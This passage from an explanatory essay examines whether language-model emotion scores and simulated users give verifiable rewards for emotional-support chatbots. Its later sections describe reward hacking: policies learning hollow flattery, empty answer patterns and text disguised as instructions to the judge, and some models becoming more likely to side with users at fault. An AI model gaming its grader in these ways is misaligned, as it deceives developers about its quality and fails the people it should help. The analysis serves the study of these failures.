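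A reward also can't depend on differences that its check doesn't detect. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows this for a logic task in which a model must either prove a statement or show that no proof exists. When the checker rejects a proof, the model may have made a mistake in proving a provable statement, or it may have bluffed by offering a proof of an unprovable one. The checker can't distinguish these failures, so a verifiable reward has to be the same for both. The same limit applies to the RLVER model that promised to attend an employee's next presentation, since nothing in the conversation shows that the promise is empty.

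A verifiable reward needs, above all, a correct answer that doesn't depend on the grader. Without one, nobody can measure the grader's error, and it is very hard to tell whether a policy is improving or exploiting the grader's mistakes.

### Testing RLVER's argument

Wang and colleagues argue for their term in three steps, and they kept both "verifiable" and "deterministic" in the version published in 2026:

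1. Each change in the emotion score follows from stated reasoning about the character's persona, goals and conversation.
2. The score is therefore deterministic and verifiable.
3. Training on it therefore avoids the reward hacking seen with learned reward models.

The simulated user writes an analysis of each reply before giving its number, but no rule converts the analysis into the number. An analysis saying that the character feels "somewhat understood" would be consistent with either +3 or +7. The analysis could also be a plausible justification for a number the model would have given anyway. Developers could test this by editing the analysis to reach the opposite conclusion, then asking for the number again. If the number hardly changed, the stated reasons would not be producing it.

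*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users who track their own anger and trust, makes scores less arbitrary by requiring the simulated user to choose a tier. A generic gesture earns 1 to 2 points, a reply that addresses the user's concern earns 3 to 5, and one that meaningfully shifts the user's stance earns 6 to 8. An outsider could then dispute a 7 by pointing out that the reply was generic.

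Even when a model reasons in writing before scoring, the same prompt can produce a different score on a second run, because language models normally sample their text. Wang and colleagues report a sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, of 1 for the policy, but they don't report one for the simulated user. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output from a model on a shared server, because tiny rounding differences can change which token has the highest probability.

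Scoring the same dialogue twice could produce noticeably different rewards. If the scores for its eight replies each varied independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, the final score would have a standard deviation of 2 × √8, or about 5.7 points. Four equally good dialogues would then receive different rewards, and GRPO would scale those differences up into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. Still, this noise would slow training more than misdirect it. A developer could remove most of it by fixing the random choices, which would make the score repeatable but no more correct.

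The harder problem for the argument is its claim that the reward is verifiable. A mathematician can work through a problem to find out whether a checker was right to mark 42 as wrong. But when the policy suggests that the simulated employee shouted because she felt invisible, and she reports +8, there is no real employee who could confirm that reaction. Wang and colleagues' stricter simulated users rejected many replies that their ordinary ones accepted. Developers may have good reasons to train with one version, but no fact about the characters makes either version's reactions the right ones.

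The conclusion about reward hacking draws on a standard argument for RLVR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that a deterministic program replaces the reward model, so there is no flawed reward model to exploit, and the only remaining danger is an incorrect answer that passes the check. RLVER's score, however, comes from DeepSeek-V3, a learned model. The model's written reasons may help people notice mistakes, but the policy trains on the score.

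Wang and colleagues trained with many kinds of user so that the policy could not exploit one shared preference, and they found that higher scores did not simply come from longer replies. Varying the users should help against tricks that please one kind of user, but not against tricks that please nearly everyone. The finding on length rules out padding, which is only one form of reward hacking. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later identified another, in which models trained this way became more likely to side with users who were at fault.

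### What a written profile can settle

Wang and colleagues could reply that the profile fixes the character's tastes before the conversation starts. An author can settle facts about a fictional person by writing them down. If the profile describes the employee as resenting unsolicited advice, a simulated user that scores such advice +8 has made a mistake that anyone can see by reading the profile.

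Developers could measure how often this happens. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its own checker by altering a correct sequence of actions in ways known to preserve or ruin it, then seeing whether the checker's verdict is right each time. For RLVER, a developer could give the same advice to two versions of the employee who differ only in their hidden intention. The score should rise for the one who wants practical help and fall for the one who wants understanding. People could also read the profiles and predict the direction of each change without seeing the scores.

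Such tests would verify only part of the reward. They would not cover replies that the profile doesn't anticipate, such as a joke, and they would do little to check the size of each change, which matters a great deal because the changes add up. For example, two simulated users could both correctly raise a character's score after each of eight good replies, one by 3 points and the other by 7. A character starting at 40 would end at 64 with the first and 96 with the second.

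Conforming to the profile also differs from helping a person. For 66 of the 500 training characters, the hidden intention is to get the other person to agree that the character was not at fault. Scoring according to these profiles means rewarding agreement, even if the character's background suggests that they share the blame.

In the Echo-N1 paper, Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, calling empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because no single ground-truth answer exists for a reply. That reason is slightly too broad, since thousands of different programs can sort a list correctly and a good set of tests will accept them all. Empathetic dialogue lacks a rule for deciding which replies are good. SAGE's profiles provide a rough rule for each character, so some of RLVER's reward can be checked, but "non-verifiable" is the more accurate description of the reward as a whole.

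The table compares a simulated user's score with four other sources of reward on the five properties. Where the developer supplies a reference answer or a rubric, the table assumes that a language model grades the replies.

| Source of reward | Repeatable | Inspectable | Independent answer | Low error | Resists optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics checker | Yes | Yes | The known solution | Yes, if the key is right | Mostly |
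| Judge with a reference answer | Not guaranteed | Reference and verdict, but not the comparison | Yes, if the question has a right answer | Measurable | Less than a program |
| Rubric | Not guaranteed | Criteria, but not how the judge applies them | For factual items only | Measurable for those items | Depends on the items |
| Simulated user's score | Not guaranteed | Profile and stated reasons, but not the choice of number | Only where the profile settles the reaction | Measurable for direction, hardly for size | Not established |
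| Real user's rating | No | No | The user's feeling, which only the user can report | Hard to measure | Poorly, since flattery can raise it |

A real user's rating does worse than the simulated score in most columns, but it is better evidence of comfort because the user has feelings that the rating can describe correctly or incorrectly. Developers who want to know whether a model comforts people shouldn't choose a simulated score just because it looks more like a mathematics check.

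### Extending verifiable rewards to open-ended tasks

Liu and colleagues point out that rule-based checks usually need problems with accessible answers. Researchers have tried several ways around this.

One option is to keep a reference answer but not require an exact match. Tang, Wang and colleagues do this in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* for long answers such as mathematical proofs, which can be correct in different wordings. Roughly, their method rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable under the model. In emotional support, the reference would be a recorded supporter's reply, and the method would favour reasoning that leads to that reply over reasoning that leads to a different but equally good one. Imitation has the same weakness because it learns from a single reply to each message.

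Developers can also divide a task and check the parts separately. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes rewards with separate components for correctness, support from sources and appropriate refusal. The checker in *Gaia2* compares an agent's actions with reference actions and uses a language-model judge for the less exact comparisons. When its developers used the checker as a reward, the agent learned to confuse the judge with strings of complex code.

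*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses checks that are better at detecting errors than at certifying success. A program that fails a test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain a fault. Where no program can do the checking, a language model searches the answer for errors, because identifying one error is easier than certifying a whole answer. According to the paper, a language model, unlike an executable test, may also reject valid answers. This approach suits emotional support better than reference answers do, because developers can list things that no reply to the employee should do, even though they can't specify the right way to comfort her.

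### What a program can check in a supportive conversation

RLVER's format reward is verifiable in the strict sense, because a program can check without any judgement whether the policy marked off its thinking as required. A program can also check the policy's output against Kardia-R1's emotion label, but a match proves only that the two agree.

Simulated conversations allow further checks because the developer knows the facts of each scenario. Suppose the employee mentions that formal complaints close on Friday. A program can check whether the policy later gives the right deadline. But if it only searched for the word "Friday", it would reject a correct reply that says "the day after tomorrow" on a Wednesday and accept a wrong one that says "the Friday after next". A more reliable check would have the policy fill in a short form after the conversation, giving the deadline, the colleague's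 role and the person who shouted. The form would test whether the policy remembered the facts, but not whether it used them well.

A rule can also check crisis referrals. In scenarios that include a risk of suicide, the program can check that the policy names a crisis line and that the number is on an approved list for the user's country. The developer also needs a rule that penalizes crisis numbers in ordinary scenarios, such as a quarrel at work, or the policy can pass by adding one to every reply. Live conversations have no labels for which users are at risk, so the check is more useful in training and testing. It also doesn't measure whether the policy offered the number with care or used it to dismiss the user.

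Claims that only a human could truthfully make, such as having a headache, are harder to catch with a word list, but there is usually a definite answer to whether a reply contains one. A judge could check for this one error, and people could then measure how often the judge missed it or reported it when it wasn't there.

The developer also has to combine these checks with the emotion score. Suppose the reward is 0.9 times the emotion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus 0.1 for passing every check. Leaving out a required crisis referral would then increase the reward whenever it raised the emotion score by more than about 0.11. If a failed check instead sets the whole reward to zero, as RLVER does for format, no improvement in the emotion score can make up for it. But GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, so the policy may first need to learn the required behaviour by imitation.

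## Whether language-model scores match what people feel

A score is reliable if regrading the same conversation, with the same grader or another, gives a similar result. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to, which for an emotion reward is how a person feels. Scores can be reliable without being valid, as in the invented example below. Two graders rate four comforting replies to the employee whose colleague presented her work as his own, and she rates how much better each reply makes her feel.

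| Reply | Grader A | Grader A again | Grader B | Her own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 40 | 42 | 52 | 60 |
| Short paragraph | 60 | 58 | 68 | 40 |
| Long paragraph | 75 | 76 | 85 | 70 |
| Three paragraphs | 90 | 90 | 99 | 50 |

Grader A's two sets of scores correlate at more than 0.99, and so do the scores of A and B. Neither grader's scores correlate with the employee's ratings at much above zero, because both graders reward length and she doesn't care about it. Adding more graders that also reward length would make the scores look even more trustworthy, and only a comparison with her own ratings would reveal the problem.

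### SAGE's evidence

The best-known evidence for SAGE's emotion score is its correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess relationships, especially in counselling. The questionnaire covers how well the helper understands the client, how much they respect the client, whether that respect is constant, and how sincere they are.

DeepSeek-V3, rather than a client, filled in the questionnaire for SAGE. The simulated user writes out its thoughts as it updates its score, and Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well those thoughts fitted 12 statements from a short version of the inventory. DeepSeek-V3 had also played the user, so the same model wrote the thoughts, chose the scores and completed the questionnaire. The correlation shows that the scores fit the thoughts, which matters because a score that contradicted its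 stated reasons would be useless. But a simulated user that reacted quite unlike a person could produce the same correlation if its scores and thoughts were consistent.

The comparison also covered only ten chat models, so the correlation is imprecise. If it is between the models' average scores, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.96.

The second correlation, 0.79, is with the quality of the dialogue. DeepSeek-V3 again provided the ratings, this time on three criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro: natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection. This is a slightly better test because it concerns what the two parties said, not the simulated user's private thoughts. However, depth of connection includes whether the user feels understood, and the tone of the simulated user's messages reveals this because it follows the score. A judge could infer much of the score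 from that tone without assessing the policy's replies.

Zhang and colleagues also had four models play the users and compared the resulting rankings of the ten chat models. The rank correlations ranged from 0.84, between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, to 0.94, between DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 with thinking. An appendix puts every pair above 0.91, which contradicts the paper's table. The average scores were less stable. GPT-4o's were much higher than DeepSeek-V3's, with the two versions of Gemini in between, at 58.3 and 63.9. Spot checks suggested that GPT-4o's scores were higher because it rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 marked down comfort that did not engage with the causes of the problem.

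This is good evidence that the scores are reliable for ranking models, but training requires reliable scores for single conversations. Each ranking uses averages over 100 conversations, and averaging can turn very weak agreement into strong agreement. Suppose two simulators each hold one conversation with every model, and their scores correlate at only 0.05. If their disagreements are independent from one conversation to the next, their averages over 100 conversations would correlate at about 0.84. GRPO compares single conversations from the same policy, four at a time in RLVER. Two simulators' scores could agree almost perfectly on which chat model is best and still differ on which of those four conversations to reinforce.

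People took part in only one of SAGE's checks. Four annotators read 100 dialogue contexts, with the same information the simulated user had, and judged whether the user's emotion score should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with SAGE 85.3 per cent of the time and with one another 78.5 per cent. SAGE matched the majority view in 90 per cent of cases. The annotators also read the thoughts SAGE generated and the score changes it predicted, and judged 89.5 per cent of them reasonable. This last result is weaker evidence, because a fluent explanation can make either direction seem reasonable.

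SAGE agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. This may be because each case has a typical answer, which SAGE gives more often than any individual annotator does. On the simplest model of this kind, in which errors are independent, an annotator would give the typical answer about 88 per cent of the time and SAGE about 97 per cent. SAGE therefore seems good at predicting what most readers of a profile would expect. But the annotators were predicting a fictional person's reaction from a description that included the person's hidden intention, and they judged only the reaction's direction. A real user comes with no such description and may not react in the typical way, and none of SAGE's checks involved asking distressed people how they felt.

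### One model as both user and scorer

In the Echo-N1 paper, Zhang and colleagues object that SAGE uses one model both to write the user's messages and to score the conversation. They warn of verbal biases and possible "collusion", which could happen without any deliberate coordination. Language models tend to be polite, so a simulated user might write "thanks, that helps" after a mediocre reply. On the next turn, the model would treat that message as evidence that the user feels better and raise the score, so the reward would partly reflect the model's own politeness.

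In their own test, one model directs the story and can see everything, including the user's progress. A second plays the user without knowing the evaluation criteria, and scoring is a separate job. This should keep the simulated user from writing messages to suit the score, but it does not prevent errors that all the models share, such as a bias toward elaborate sympathy.

There is also a case for SAGE's design, because in real life the person in a conversation can report how it felt, while a separate judge has to work from the text. If the employee writes "thanks, I'll think about it" but privately feels brushed off, a simulated user that keeps track of her thoughts can lower the score, while an outside judge may treat the thanks as sincere. The best way to choose between the designs would be to have real people rate their own conversations and see which design's scores better predict those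 ratings.

The Echo-N1 team might not accept the result, because they distrust people's reports too. They argue that users don't consistently know what kind of empathy they need. For example, someone may say they like enthusiastic replies but want calm, practical help when under stress. The team also expects annotators to drift towards their own preferences. The first point is a fair criticism of asking people in advance what they prefer, but a much weaker criticism of asking how they feel after a particular reply, which is what an emotion score is supposed to estimate. If neither users nor annotators can correct the judge, it is also hard to see what evidence could show that the judge was wrong.

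### Training and testing with the same simulator

RLVER used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate users in both training and testing. A high test score therefore doesn't show whether the policy learned what comforts people or only what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly.

Wang and colleagues could point out that SAGE's rankings stay similar when other models play the user, but the ten ranked models had not been trained on any simulator's scores. Training on one simulator's scores reinforces whatever raises them, including responses that other simulators would score lower, so simulators may agree less about a model trained this way. For instance, if GPT-4o had played the users in training, the policy might have learned to say that everything will be fine, and then scored poorly with DeepSeek-V3.

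Another answer is that the trained policies also improved on other tasks. The best evidence is the 24-point gain in everyday chit-chat, although that test still used SAGE's scoring method. Wang and colleagues also cite gains in five broader abilities as "an external and objective evaluation", but a language model graded those as well.

PEER gives better support for transfer, because its SAGE score rose without any training on SAGE's simulated users. A policy can evidently learn something from one language-model grader that also earns higher scores from a different one. Whether it also pleases people depends on how closely simulated users resemble them.

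### Simulated users compared with real ones

Several studies in 2026 compared simulated users with people, mostly in customer service and similar tasks. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, a benchmark built on records of real behaviour, found that simulated users were more polite than real users, hedged more and did more to avoid embarrassing anyone. Real users were more direct and more emotional, particularly about failed services and late deliveries. *Lost in Simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measured similar differences.

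| Measure | Simulated users | Real users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns with words such as "please" or "thank you" | 39.2% | 19.9% | *Lost in Simulation* |
| User turns that contain a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | *Lost in Simulation* |
| Short user turns | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 29.0% | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* |
| Tasks the AI agent completed | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* |

The last row shows that, in practice, most simulated users made the agents look more capable than they were with people. This was because simulated users volunteered all the relevant information at the start, cooperated when the agent made mistakes and never became truly frustrated.

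A simulator that suits one population may misrepresent another. In *Lost in Simulation*, Nigerian participants asked questions in 4.3 per cent of their turns, less than half the overall human rate. Telling the simulated users to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps between them and human users.

SAGE's users are probably less agreeable than these, because their prompt requires a negative tone when the score is low and lets them end the conversation. But they may still be too articulate. The real employee might just type "whatever", so that the policy has to infer what went wrong, whereas a simulated one is likely to explain that the reply did not address her humiliation. A SAGE character also keeps one hidden intention throughout, whereas the real employee may want sympathy for ten minutes and then a draft email. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent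 LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing simulators for failing to model how several needs coexist and change from turn to turn.

Differences in style would matter little if policies trained with simulated users still worked for people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO, with the same judges and rubric, and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real people had written to assistants like ChatGPT. Then 283 people talked to the resulting assistants and said which they preferred.

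The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned steadily higher rewards, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6 per cent of the time (margin of error 4.2 points), so the training had no detectable benefit for them. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained version and 57.3 per cent of those with the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

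Suh and colleagues tried to improve the role-playing simulator and measured the effect on WildBench, a benchmark in which language models grade responses to real users' requests. Assistants trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained version in 55.4 per cent of cases. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 59.9 per cent, and adding personas such as an impatient user raised it to 61.3 per cent. Assistants trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages won 68.4 per cent of the time. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no clear gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75.0 per cent.

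Suh and colleagues tested general requests, not distress, and took the reward from outside judges. Their personas were also much less detailed than SAGE's characters. Still, there are reasons to expect a similar problem in emotional support. SAGE's users are also role-playing models, and the choice of simulator in the experiment mattered most for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, which have no correct answer. It made no significant difference in mathematics or programming.

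The study also suggests that developers can detect problems by changing the simulated user. Assistants trained with role-players did much worse when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still did well with role-players that weren't used in its training. Developers could run a similar test on RLVER's policy, using simulated users built from real seekers' messages. If its score fell far below 79.2, they would know something was wrong without having to recruit distressed people.

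The reward used to train such simulators also needs care. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. When a judge rewarded it for matching the meaning and content of the real reply, its reward kept rising, but its replies became wordy and over-accommodating. Two human annotators compared 100 of these replies with the real ones and never preferred the model's. A copy trained to reproduce the real replies won 47 per cent of such comparisons, close to the 50 per cent expected if its replies were as good as the real ones.

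### Judges compared with human raters

Language-model judges match people better than simulated users do in some comparisons, but the result depends on which people are used. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 200 English conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Crowd workers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three communication experts, who were also co-authors, answered 21 questions about empathy. For some conversations, the person who shared the problem had also rated the reply they received.

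The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Its value is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

| Raters compared | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.58 |
| Experts and Gemini | 0.60 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.33 |
| Crowd workers and the people seeking support | 0.33 |
| Experts and the people seeking support | 0.11 |

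The last two rows cover only six questions from one of the four sets of conversations. In that set, Gemini's agreement with the experts was between 0.45 and 0.75 on every question. Gemini thus rated replies much as the experts did, but the experts' ratings barely matched those of the people the replies were meant to help. A developer who validates a judge against experts could find high agreement and still know very little about whether the replies comfort people.

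Kumar and colleagues warn that the people seeking support may have inflated their ratings out of politeness, and that crowd workers may have done the same, which would make those two groups look more alike than they are. Inflation would also lower the experts' agreement with the support seekers, even if both ranked the replies in the same order, which is what matters most for a training reward. For example, if experts rate three replies 2, 3 and 4 and support seekers rate them 5, 6 and 7, the order is the same but weighted kappa is only 0.13. The low agreement might therefore be partly due to support seekers rating more generously.

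*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a second dataset, avoids this difficulty by reporting rank correlations. In it, 109 office workers held 695 conversations with language models about work and personal matters and rated the empathy of each reply. A language model then predicted these ratings on a five-level scale. It chose the right level 48.7 per cent of the time, and its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with the users' ratings. This is clearly better than guessing but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Users' comments suggest this is partly because they often judged replies by expectations they had never mentioned in the conversation.

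In the same data, a single poor reply substantially lowered users' ratings of the whole conversation. SAGE keeps a running total, from which a terrible reply subtracts at most 10 points, and one good reply can add them all back. If distressed people react as these office workers did, SAGE penalizes isolated blunders too lightly.

However, users miss some things that trained judges can notice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two language-model judges and two clinically trained raters score 60 supportive replies for soothing, for offering another perspective, and for endorsing the user's view of events. The language-model judges' agreement with the clinicians' average ranged from 0.63 to 0.72. Lay raters noticed only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both clinicians had marked, and found the replies about equally helpful whether the model was playing a friend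 or a therapist. Language-model judges may therefore be useful for assessing what a reply does even when they are poor at predicting how it feels, though the sample is small and the two clinicians agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement, at 0.40.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) is consistent with this. In its study of an exercise-coaching chatbot, users had trouble telling more empathetic versions from less empathetic ones, but an analysis using Gemini's empathy ratings suggested that they still benefited from the extra empathy.

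Language-model judges may not simply be favouring their own style when they score model replies above human ones, because human raters have similar preferences. The judge in the MINT experiments gave human supporters lower marks for empathy than an untrained model. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), human raters scored replies from three language models between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology. However, these raters were reading replies to other people's Reddit posts. Someone who received the same template every evening might tire of it, and scores from those raters or from a judge that sees one reply at a time would not reflect that.

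Most of this evidence comes from English conversations. Echo-N1's developers test their model's knowledge of Chinese culture because they are building it for Chinese users. What counts as warm or intrusive varies between cultures, so a judge that agrees with American counsellors may need to be checked again before it is used to reward replies in another language.

### Trials in which people talk to the trained model

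People have talked to policies trained with older kinds of emotion reward. Crowd workers chatted with the models that Jaques and colleagues trained on users' sentiment and laughter, and other people played support seekers in conversations with SUPPORTER. The papers on RLVER, Echo-N1, Kardia-R1, PEER, MINT and RLFF-ESC report no trial in which distressed people talked to the trained policy, so the gains from language-model emotion rewards remain untested on the people they are meant to help. Where these papers used human evaluators, the evaluators read finished replies.

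The trial need not be very large, since Suh, Raj and colleagues estimated preferences to within about four percentage points with 283 participants. Developers could randomly assign people with everyday troubles to talk with the model from before or after training, and ask them how they felt at the start and end of the conversation. A simulated user could then give an emotion score based on the same transcript and a short profile of the person. Comparing the two groups would show whether training had helped, and the correlation between people's answers and the simulated scores would be the first direct measure of the reward's validity.

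## How a model learns to exploit a language-model judge

As in the sorting program example, a judge that looks accurate in testing can still reward the wrong replies during training, because training changes what the policy writes. Replies that the judge wrongly rewards can be rare in the test but come to make up most of the policy's output.

The objective with the KL penalty shows how far this can go. The policy that maximises it gives each reply a probability proportional to

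starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's replies is hollow flattery, which the judge wrongly scores at 1.0, and the judge correctly scores the rest at 0.4. A test on these replies would find the judge 99.9 per cent accurate. But the best policy under this reward would produce flattery 29 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, and more than 99 per cent of the time with β at 0.05.

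The judge may also become less accurate as the policy changes. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and that superficial signs of quality can decide the score on such outputs.

### Better at first, then worse

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies, then trained policies against these smaller proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In reinforcement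 learning it followed

gold score = d × (a − b × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back at its starting level of zero when d reaches 7.4.

Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones but did not over-optimise more, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

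The fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy has systematic errors that a policy can exploit. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, the policy would make only half the progress that the proxy indicated, but the gold score would never fall. Lambert's distinction between noisy human feedback and biased AI feedback is therefore important here. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs when models learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

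Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with current language-model judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and strong (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. They used a separate panel of three leading models from different companies only to check the results.

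At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

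The wrongly credited answers met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or were merely on the right topic. A judge using an emotional-support rubric would be prone to the same mistakes. For example, if a criterion requires the reply to name the user's feeling and connect it to its cause, a lenient judge might credit "That sounds so hard."

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

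A developer who knows a judge's flaws still doesn't know which one the policy will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from the policy and the judge together:

exposure = how often the policy produces a flawed pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

The second factor is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards. Suppose a step has 256 responses, 2 per cent of them show pattern A, and the judge accepts A 60 per cent of the time. Pattern A earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewards per step. If pattern B appears in 1 per cent of responses and the judge accepts it 90 per cent of the time, it earns about 2.3. The policy should exploit A first, even though the judge accepts a larger share of B responses.

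Lyu and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems. The judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. None of the 14 patterns contained any mathematics. They included bare punctuation, random characters, unsupported claims to be correct, text disguised as an instruction to the judge, and phrases that introduce reasoning with none after them.

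By itself, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced only 19 responses out of 174,760 that matched any of the patterns, too few for exploitation to begin. The researchers therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and rotated these rates across three starting models. The same pattern was thus common in one starting model and rare in another, while the judge's vulnerability to it stayed the same, which makes the experiment a causal test of the policy's contribution.

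The 36 main runs, spread across seven judges, each lasted 300 steps of GRPO. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them. The table compares how well four measurements made before training predicted this. The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. It gives the probability that a measurement ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where guessing would score 0.5.

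| Measurement | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest | Exploited pattern ranked above unexploited |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate separates at-risk patterns from the rest nearly as well as exposure does, but it is much worse at predicting which pattern the model exploits first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had the highest product of the two factors, though it ranked first on neither.

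The judges' ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing did. Fine-tuning raised one judge's accuracy from 93.3 to 97.9 per cent, but on hard problems policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes a related case in which a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test, but training with it produced better policies.

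Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation took hold. Based on the fitted curve, this would happen at about step 89 for pattern A above and step 119 for pattern B. No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold in the main runs.

The 12 runs shared only three starting models, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes. Six further runs, each with its own starting model, are more convincing. The researchers seeded two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two factors alone gave different predictions. They recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model exploited first and the period in which exploitation began.

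### Why hard prompts raise the risk

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on problems it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the empty patterns about 15 per cent of the time on both sets, so their acceptance rate does not explain the difference.

GRPO's comparison of attempts within a group explains much of this. An exploit has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight attempts that the judge accepts, but only 0.54 if it is one of six accepted. In the actual runs, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Removing the division by the standard deviation would not solve this, because Lyu and colleagues calculate that the advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems.

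To become more common, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's typical response. On easy problems, vulnerable judges accepted 61 to 67 per cent of all responses early in training, so a pattern accepted 60 per cent of the time would on average become less common. On hard problems they accepted only 19 to 23 per cent, so the same pattern would become more common.

This also explains why a second exploit can replace the first. Once pattern A fills most of the groups, the average acceptance rate approaches 60 per cent. Pattern B, which is accepted 90 per cent of the time, then starts to earn a positive advantage if the policy still produces it. The second exploit replaced the first in three of the six runs with two seeded patterns. Exposure measured before training predicts the first exploit but not later ones.

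In emotional support, the hard prompts are the users the starting model rarely satisfies. Before training, RLVER's model failed in 76 per cent of its conversations, so almost all its users were hard at first. If three of four conversations with a character fail and the fourth succeeds through lavish praise, GRPO gives the praise a large advantage. This extrapolates from judges that gave only a yes or no, whereas an emotion score can reward partial success.

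The experiments are also limited to one small policy, problems with whole-number answers, and known flaws that the researchers had planted. They could use a hidden program to identify wrong answers that had been accepted, but no program can do the same for hollow words of comfort. Dialogue may be more vulnerable to exploitation in one respect, because chat models already praise and reassure people often. If 20 per cent of 256 replies contained hollow praise and the judge overrated 30 per cent of those, the policy would receive about 15 undeserved rewards per step, even if nobody had planted a flaw.

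### Exploits in ordinary conversation

The exploits found in dialogue look much more like normal replies. Gandhi and colleagues trained a model to match real people's replies. It became wordy, restated details of the conversation, asked unnecessary questions and repeated recent turns word for word. It also used brackets to offer several possible replies at once, presumably because one of them might match.

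The researchers filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but new exploits appeared. Letting the model think before replying raised the judge's reward to about 1.8 out of 2, compared with 1.4 without thinking, but made the model worse at predicting what people had really said. The average log-probability it assigned to their words fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 without thinking and −10.2 with it. Thinking helped the model optimize for whatever the reward measured, which is a reason for caution about RLVER's higher scores with thinking.

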